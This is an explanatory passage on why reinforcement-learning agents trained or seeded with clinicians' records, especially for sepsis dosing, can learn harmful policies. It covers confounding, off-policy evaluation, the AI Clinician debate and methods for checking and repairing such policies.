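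Adding more records of the same kind only makes the wrong estimates more precise. Letting the agent act can correct them, but this is slow and dangerous. Its untreated patients survive 70% of the time, which is below its estimate but still above the 67% survival in its records of treated patients. It therefore has to try the treatment at random to learn that the true survival rate with treatment is 77.5%. If it acts at random one time in ten and samples all its transitions uniformly, its estimate for treatment overtakes its estimate for no treatment after about 1,200 patients. By then, about 50 more people would have died than under the doctors.

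*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar thought experiment to explain why "never treat" can look like a good policy. Recording severity can't fully fix this, because part of what a doctor reacts to never reaches the record. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives clinicians' overall impression of a patient as an example, and says that the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely true.

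### Changed conditions, other goals and plain mistakes

Records can also mislead if conditions have changed since people made them. García and Fernández's safe parking library, for example, stopped being safe once the steering error grew. A trader's records from years when prices recovered after every fall would teach an agent to buy whenever prices drop, which could ruin a fund when prices keep falling. According to the same review, changes in hospital practice can make a model less accurate.

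An expert's goal sometimes differs from the one in the reward. When a dying patient's family and doctors agree to stop life support, the staff withdraw drugs to avoid prolonging suffering. An agent rewarded for survival observes a very sick patient and a falling dose.

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) looked for the effects of this in two models trained on MIMIC-III. One model is given the previous doses and learns to copy the clinicians' next dose. The other is not given them and learns partly from outcomes, using conservative Q-learning. The copying model was better by the usual measures. Its error in predicting the clinicians' doses was about an eighth of the other model's, and its estimated value was slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4).

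Ren and Liao then changed only lactate in the test patients' records, setting it to 15 different levels. Lactate rises in severe sepsis, and guidelines call for more intensive treatment as it rises. The second model increased its combined dose of fluids and blood-pressure drugs by about 10%, whereas the copying model cut its dose by about 15% at moderate to high levels. In another test, they lowered blood pressure alone, then lowered it while also raising heart rate and lactate. On newer records from the same hospital, the copying model gave less of the blood-pressure drugs in the second case, even though the patient was sicker.

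This is good evidence that a model can imitate doctors closely and still respond to danger in the wrong direction. It is weaker evidence that comfort care was the cause, because the records don't label the goal of care and the two models differ in their inputs, training and use of value estimates. The lactate result also comes from only one training run per model, and there may be no real patients whose lactate rises sharply while everything else stays normal.

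The expert can also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, points out that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what experts did, assumes that their decisions were optimal. Q-learning doesn't need this assumption, but it needs a reward that penalizes the expert's mistakes. For example, intensive-care doctors often give large amounts of fluid to raise blood pressure, but the fluid may harm the organs later. If the reward depends on the next blood-pressure reading, the agent learns to do the same.

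Finally, somebody may have altered the records on purpose. A few false transitions can determine an action's value if the data contains only a handful for that action, but they barely change it if there are thousands. Checks for impossible values will not catch plausible false records, so engineers also have to control editing access to the data and log every change.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

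Several of these problems came up in an argument about sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced an agent that chooses both doses. They argued that current dosing was suboptimal and probably harmed some patients.

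The AI Clinician sorts each four-hour period of a patient's record into one of 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of doses. Its designers used the records to estimate how patients move between states after each combination, then computed the best policy for that model, with a reward of 100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying. They used no replay buffer, but an agent seeded with the same transitions would learn from the same evidence. The resulting policy scored well above the clinicians in off-policy evaluation.

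The evaluation method also rated a policy of giving no drugs above the doctors in most of 500 repetitions. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation. The method, a form of importance sampling, gives the most weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. If the policy departs from the doctors in difficult cases, those cases hardly count towards its score, while the deaths in them still count against the doctors.

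Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, the agent recommended nothing even though blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period. They attributed this partly to the reward, which covers only long-term survival, and partly to the four-hour periods, which can hide a sudden fall in pressure.

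In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy is misleading, because it discards every patient who received a drug and so describes only the healthiest. They denied that the same bias explained their own result, pointing out that the AI Clinician gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They called the single patient cherry-picked and noted that the real doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, perhaps for reasons not in the record. They defended the long-term reward with evidence that treatments aimed at short-term targets such as blood pressure can reduce survival.

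The reply is convincing about the reward and about the danger of arguing from one patient, especially one treated by a different model. It is less convincing about the evaluation, because the higher vasopressor doses show that the AI Clinician has not learned to do nothing, but its score could still be inaccurate. Its designers described it as "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and called for prospective tests.

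More recent work often has the same difficulty. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) measures, among other things, how often its policy agrees with clinicians, because it cannot test the policy on live patients. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the clinicians also made. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) write that earlier studies often used strategies that could produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. In *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) ask whether a policy that beats doctors in retrospective simulations has improved on their decisions or only imitated flawed data in a complex way.

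Some researchers now try to measure how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a result. The 2025 OVISS study used data from more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, one of the vasopressors, and projected 19% lower odds of death under its policy. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, uses this study to explain the E-value. It gives the example of an E-value of 1.46, which means that a hidden factor could explain the result away if it was associated with both the drug and the outcome by a ratio of 1.46. In the 200-patient example, severe illness is four times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and it multiplies the risk of death by at least five. A much weaker factor that remained after adjusting for everything in the record could therefore still explain away such a result.

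### Are the situations similar, and is the advice correct?

The simplest check before seeding is to measure how close the states in the human data are to the agent's and leave out those too far away. This catches records of children in a data set for adults, or of a car on roads the agent will never use. García and Fernández used the same kind of distance to decide when their teacher should take over.

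In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) doubt that such a distance is useful in many situations. Trivial differences in ten measurements can put two patients far apart, while two others can be close despite an important difference, such as an allergy. A distance also can't include a variable that nobody recorded, and it doesn't reveal a change in what happens next. For example, the delivery cart approaches a bend in the same state on the old floor and the new one, but driving fast is worthwhile on only one of them.

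One method looks for actions that are bad in every task the agent has already solved. For each task, it measures how much worse an action is than the best one, as a fraction of the best value. It then scores the action by multiplying the average of these figures by a measure of how consistent they are. Driving into a wall might get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 in three tasks, for a score of about 0.87. Turning left might get 0.9, 0 and 0, for a score of 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, only driving into a wall becomes part of the safety knowledge that the agent takes to the next task. The average mostly determines the score here, because with three tasks and figures between 0 and 1, the consistency measure can't fall below about 0.89.

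This avoids some of the problems with distances, but it works in a new environment only if mostly the same actions are bad there. It would also reject a warning that applies to only one task, even if the warning is vital there.

Karimpanal and colleagues derive a relation between the correctness of the prior knowledge and the chance that the agent takes an unsafe action while exploring. As a simpler illustration, suppose three of ten possible actions are unsafe, and a filter based on human advice judges each action correctly with some probability. If the filter is right nine times in ten, an agent that explores at random among the accepted actions will choose an unsafe one about 4.5% of the time. If the filter is right half the time, the figure is 30%, the same as with no filter. If it is right only three times in ten, the figure is 50%, so the advice makes exploration more dangerous.

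The calculation treats every error alike, but a filter that is right about 90% of actions is useless if the 10% it gets wrong are the lethal ones. Average return, which Li and colleagues used to decide whether to keep old data, has a similar weakness, since success in many routine cases can hide bad advice about emergencies. A more direct test is to count crashes during training, as García and Fernández did for their helicopter's different starting libraries.

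### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

Off-policy evaluation can catch a bad policy if the records include enough patients who received the treatment it recommends, along with the reasons for treating. In the 200-patient example, it gives the correct death rate for never treating, 30%, when the state includes severity. Each untreated severe patient gets a weight of 5, because only one in five severe patients went untreated, and each untreated mild patient gets a weight of 1.25. Without severity, every untreated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimate drops to 18%, which wrongly confirms the bad policy.

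Even when the state is complete, the data may include too few patients who were treated as a new policy would treat them. Patients in the AI Clinician's records had about 14 decisions each. Suppose the new policy always gives the same dose in the same state and agrees with the doctors 70% of the time, independently at each step. All 14 decisions would then match for only about one patient in 150, or 136 of the 20,090 admissions in Ji and colleagues' copy of the data. At 50% agreement, only one admission would match. The matching patients are also likely to be the easy cases, on which almost everyone would agree.

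Some methods avoid this by using a model to predict what would have happened. These predictions are least reliable for treatments doctors rarely gave. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which trained an agent to choose the intensity of herbal treatment, acknowledges that its estimates for rare treatments rest on prediction, not direct clinical evidence. It therefore limits the agent to intensities doctors had used.

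### Reading one patient's record at a time

Ji and colleagues' method includes clinicians in the check. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for two kinds of suspicious case: states where the policy recommended a rare and much more aggressive treatment, and patients whose predicted outcome was far better than the real one. For each case, they used the model to simulate what would happen under its own policy and compared the result with the patient's medical notes.

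The first patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors usually gave patients in her state 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressors. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, although she had shown signs of fluid in the lungs and the extra volume would probably have increased the risk of this complication. Her state occurred 632 times in the training data, and doctors chose the recommended treatment only six times. All six patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the usual treatment. If both treatments had the same survival rate, all six patients would still survive 60% of the time.

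The second patient died of lung cancer and pneumonia, but all the simulated versions of him survived. The model did not include cancer as a variable, and no dose of fluid or vasopressor would have cured it. His doctors and family chose comfort care 12 days after his trajectory in the data ended. The original study tried to exclude such patients by removing those who died within 24 hours of the end of their data after staff had stopped their vasopressors, but this rule missed him.

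Two patients are weak evidence, so Ji and colleagues used them to decide what to test in the whole data set. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, doctors had given it 6.4 times on average, compared with 154.5 times for the most common treatment. The policy recommended vasopressors in 87 of these states, although the most common treatment included no vasopressors in 99 of them.

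Ji and colleagues also found that the model predicted patients would leave intensive care too soon. The designers had cut every record off after 20 steps and treated the cutoff as the end of the stay, so the model learned that a patient in critical condition might be discharged at any moment. Komorowski and colleagues had defended the model by showing that its average stay, 14.5 steps, matched the real average of 14.4. But when Ji and colleagues compared the full range of stays, they found that far too many of the simulated ones were very short.

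Clinicians can spot absurd advice this way, but they may not notice bad advice that looks reasonable. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis patient is "largely unknowable", so a doctor often can't tell from one case whether a different dose would have helped. The method also selects extreme cases, so a policy that gives every patient slightly too much fluid would produce nothing surprising to inspect.

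### Leaving records out

An engineer can test a batch of records by training the agent with and without it. For example, if the policy stops recommending vasopressors when the survivors' six transitions are removed, the recommendation depends on too little evidence. Comparing García and Fernández's libraries was a version of this test. So was the experiment in which Gulcehre and colleagues' agent learned a throwing task only after they added 30 demonstrations.

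The test can't detect a flaw shared by all the records. If an engineer removes half of the 200 patients at random, treated patients still die more often than untreated ones, and the agent still learns not to treat. The result can also change just because training started from a different random seed, so each version needs several runs. Testing 20 batches with five runs each takes 100 training runs, plus five with all the data. If the policy does change, someone still has to decide which version is right, because records that make an agent much more cautious could be mistaken or could be the only ones that describe a real danger.

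### Finding failures and adding repairs

Engineers can also search for the agent's mistakes after training and add only the records it needs. Fuzzing, a method from software testing, tries many varied inputs to find ones that make a program fail. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) adapted fuzzing to reinforcement learning in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* and tested it on four levels of Super Mario Bros. and on small grid worlds.

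1. A search program looks for one way to complete the task. Whenever it fails, it goes back and tries something else. The places it has to return to are close to danger but still have a safe way out.
2. Starting from that one solution, the program changes, removes and recombines actions over 5,000 attempts to produce many different successful runs.
3. The trained agent starts from each dangerous place and acts for a limited number of steps. One action in a hundred is random, so the test also covers small slips.
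4. Wherever the agent fails, the program collects nearby steps from the successful runs and puts them in a demonstration buffer.
5. The agent trains again with a version of DQfD. The share of demonstrations rises gradually from zero to half of each batch, to avoid a sudden change in the data.
6. The tests start again, with another repair if necessary.

The repairs worked, but not on the first attempt. On the game's third level, the first repair removed nearly all the test failures, but the agent's score stayed low because it kept dying in a place that no test covered. On the fourth level, the first repair corrected most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, making the agent less safe overall. A second repair solved most of these problems, though one test still failed in three of the five runs. Training the original agent for longer did not make it safer on either level.

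In the grid world with lava, the share of failed tests fell to 0.6% after the repair. Tappler and colleagues write that it was 16% before, but their chart's scale ends at 3%, so the correct figure may be 1.6%.

In fuzzing, a program chooses the actions without a doctor's private impression of the patient, so the actions are not confounded as they are in hospital records. But fuzzing needs an environment in which thousands of failures do no harm, and Tappler and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from the same environment that the agent sees. For medicine, that means a simulator. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a simulator learned from clinical data can amplify the bias in those data if the simulator is wrong. If engineers built one from the 200 patients without recording severity, every treated patient in it would have a higher risk of death. Fuzzing would then make treatment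 look dangerous and supply demonstrations of withholding it.

### The most useful records are the hardest to trust

Tappler and colleagues start their tests in states where one choice leads to failure and another avoids it. An agent has the most to learn in these states, but human data on them are usually scarcest because competent people stay out of them. In the intensive-care records that Frost and colleagues studied, staff responded to high glucose about 19 times as often as to low glucose, even though low glucose can kill much faster.

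Each error matters more when records are scarce. If 2,000 records describe a routine decision, one patient wrongly recorded as a survivor changes the estimated death rate by 0.05 percentage points. If 20 records describe an emergency, the same error changes it by 5 points. A wrong dose also does the most damage in an emergency.

Removing doubtful records makes the data cleaner but can also remove what the agent needs to learn. Jeter and colleagues kept only patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, to be sure that everyone in their data needed treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that whether to start a drug at all is one of the hardest decisions, and that these data include no patients whose doctors decided against one. The AI Clinician excluded any treatment that doctors had used fewer than five times in a given patient state. The treatment with six survivors passed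 this filter. A limit of 50 would have excluded it, but also most of the data on rare emergencies.

### Should experts vet the data, or should the learner discount them?

One view is that people must vet the data before training, because the data can have flaws that no algorithm can detect. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* used conservative Q-learning and states that this method can't remove confounding, measurement errors or bias in how doctors chose patients for treatment. A doctor who reads that a patient's family chose comfort care can tell that the falling dose doesn't show how to treat sepsis.

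The other view is that vetting is slow and depends on the same judgment that the agent is supposed to improve. At ten minutes per patient, reviewing 20,090 admissions would take about 3,350 hours. Reviewers may also reject a better decision because it is unusual. Lin's agents could learn from poor teachers, and Song and colleagues' replay buffer reduced the influence of bad data without anyone labelling it. *Smart Imitator* is a recent system for learning from imperfect clinical decisions about sepsis and diabetes. Its reported results are better than those of earlier methods, but they come from off-policy evaluation, which can share the flaws of the data.

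Automatic corrections can also work against each other. Ren and Liao's better model gives a transition less weight if its action is common for that kind of patient, so routine withdrawals of treatment count for less. The same rule gives more weight to rare actions, including any that look good only because six patients happened to survive. Conservative Q-learning, which the model also uses, has the opposite effect, and Ren and Liao did not test how much the balance between the two depends on the limits they set on the weights.

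Leaving it to the learner makes most sense when the mistake shows in the recorded outcome. If doctors give a harmful dose and patients visibly get worse because of it, Q-learning can lower the dose's value, and a reviewer who deleted those records would remove a useful warning. But if the records omit the reason for a decision, reweighting the existing columns can't reliably recover it. For the 200 patients, a doctor would only need to add one column marking each as severe or mild, and the same algorithm would then learn to treat them all.
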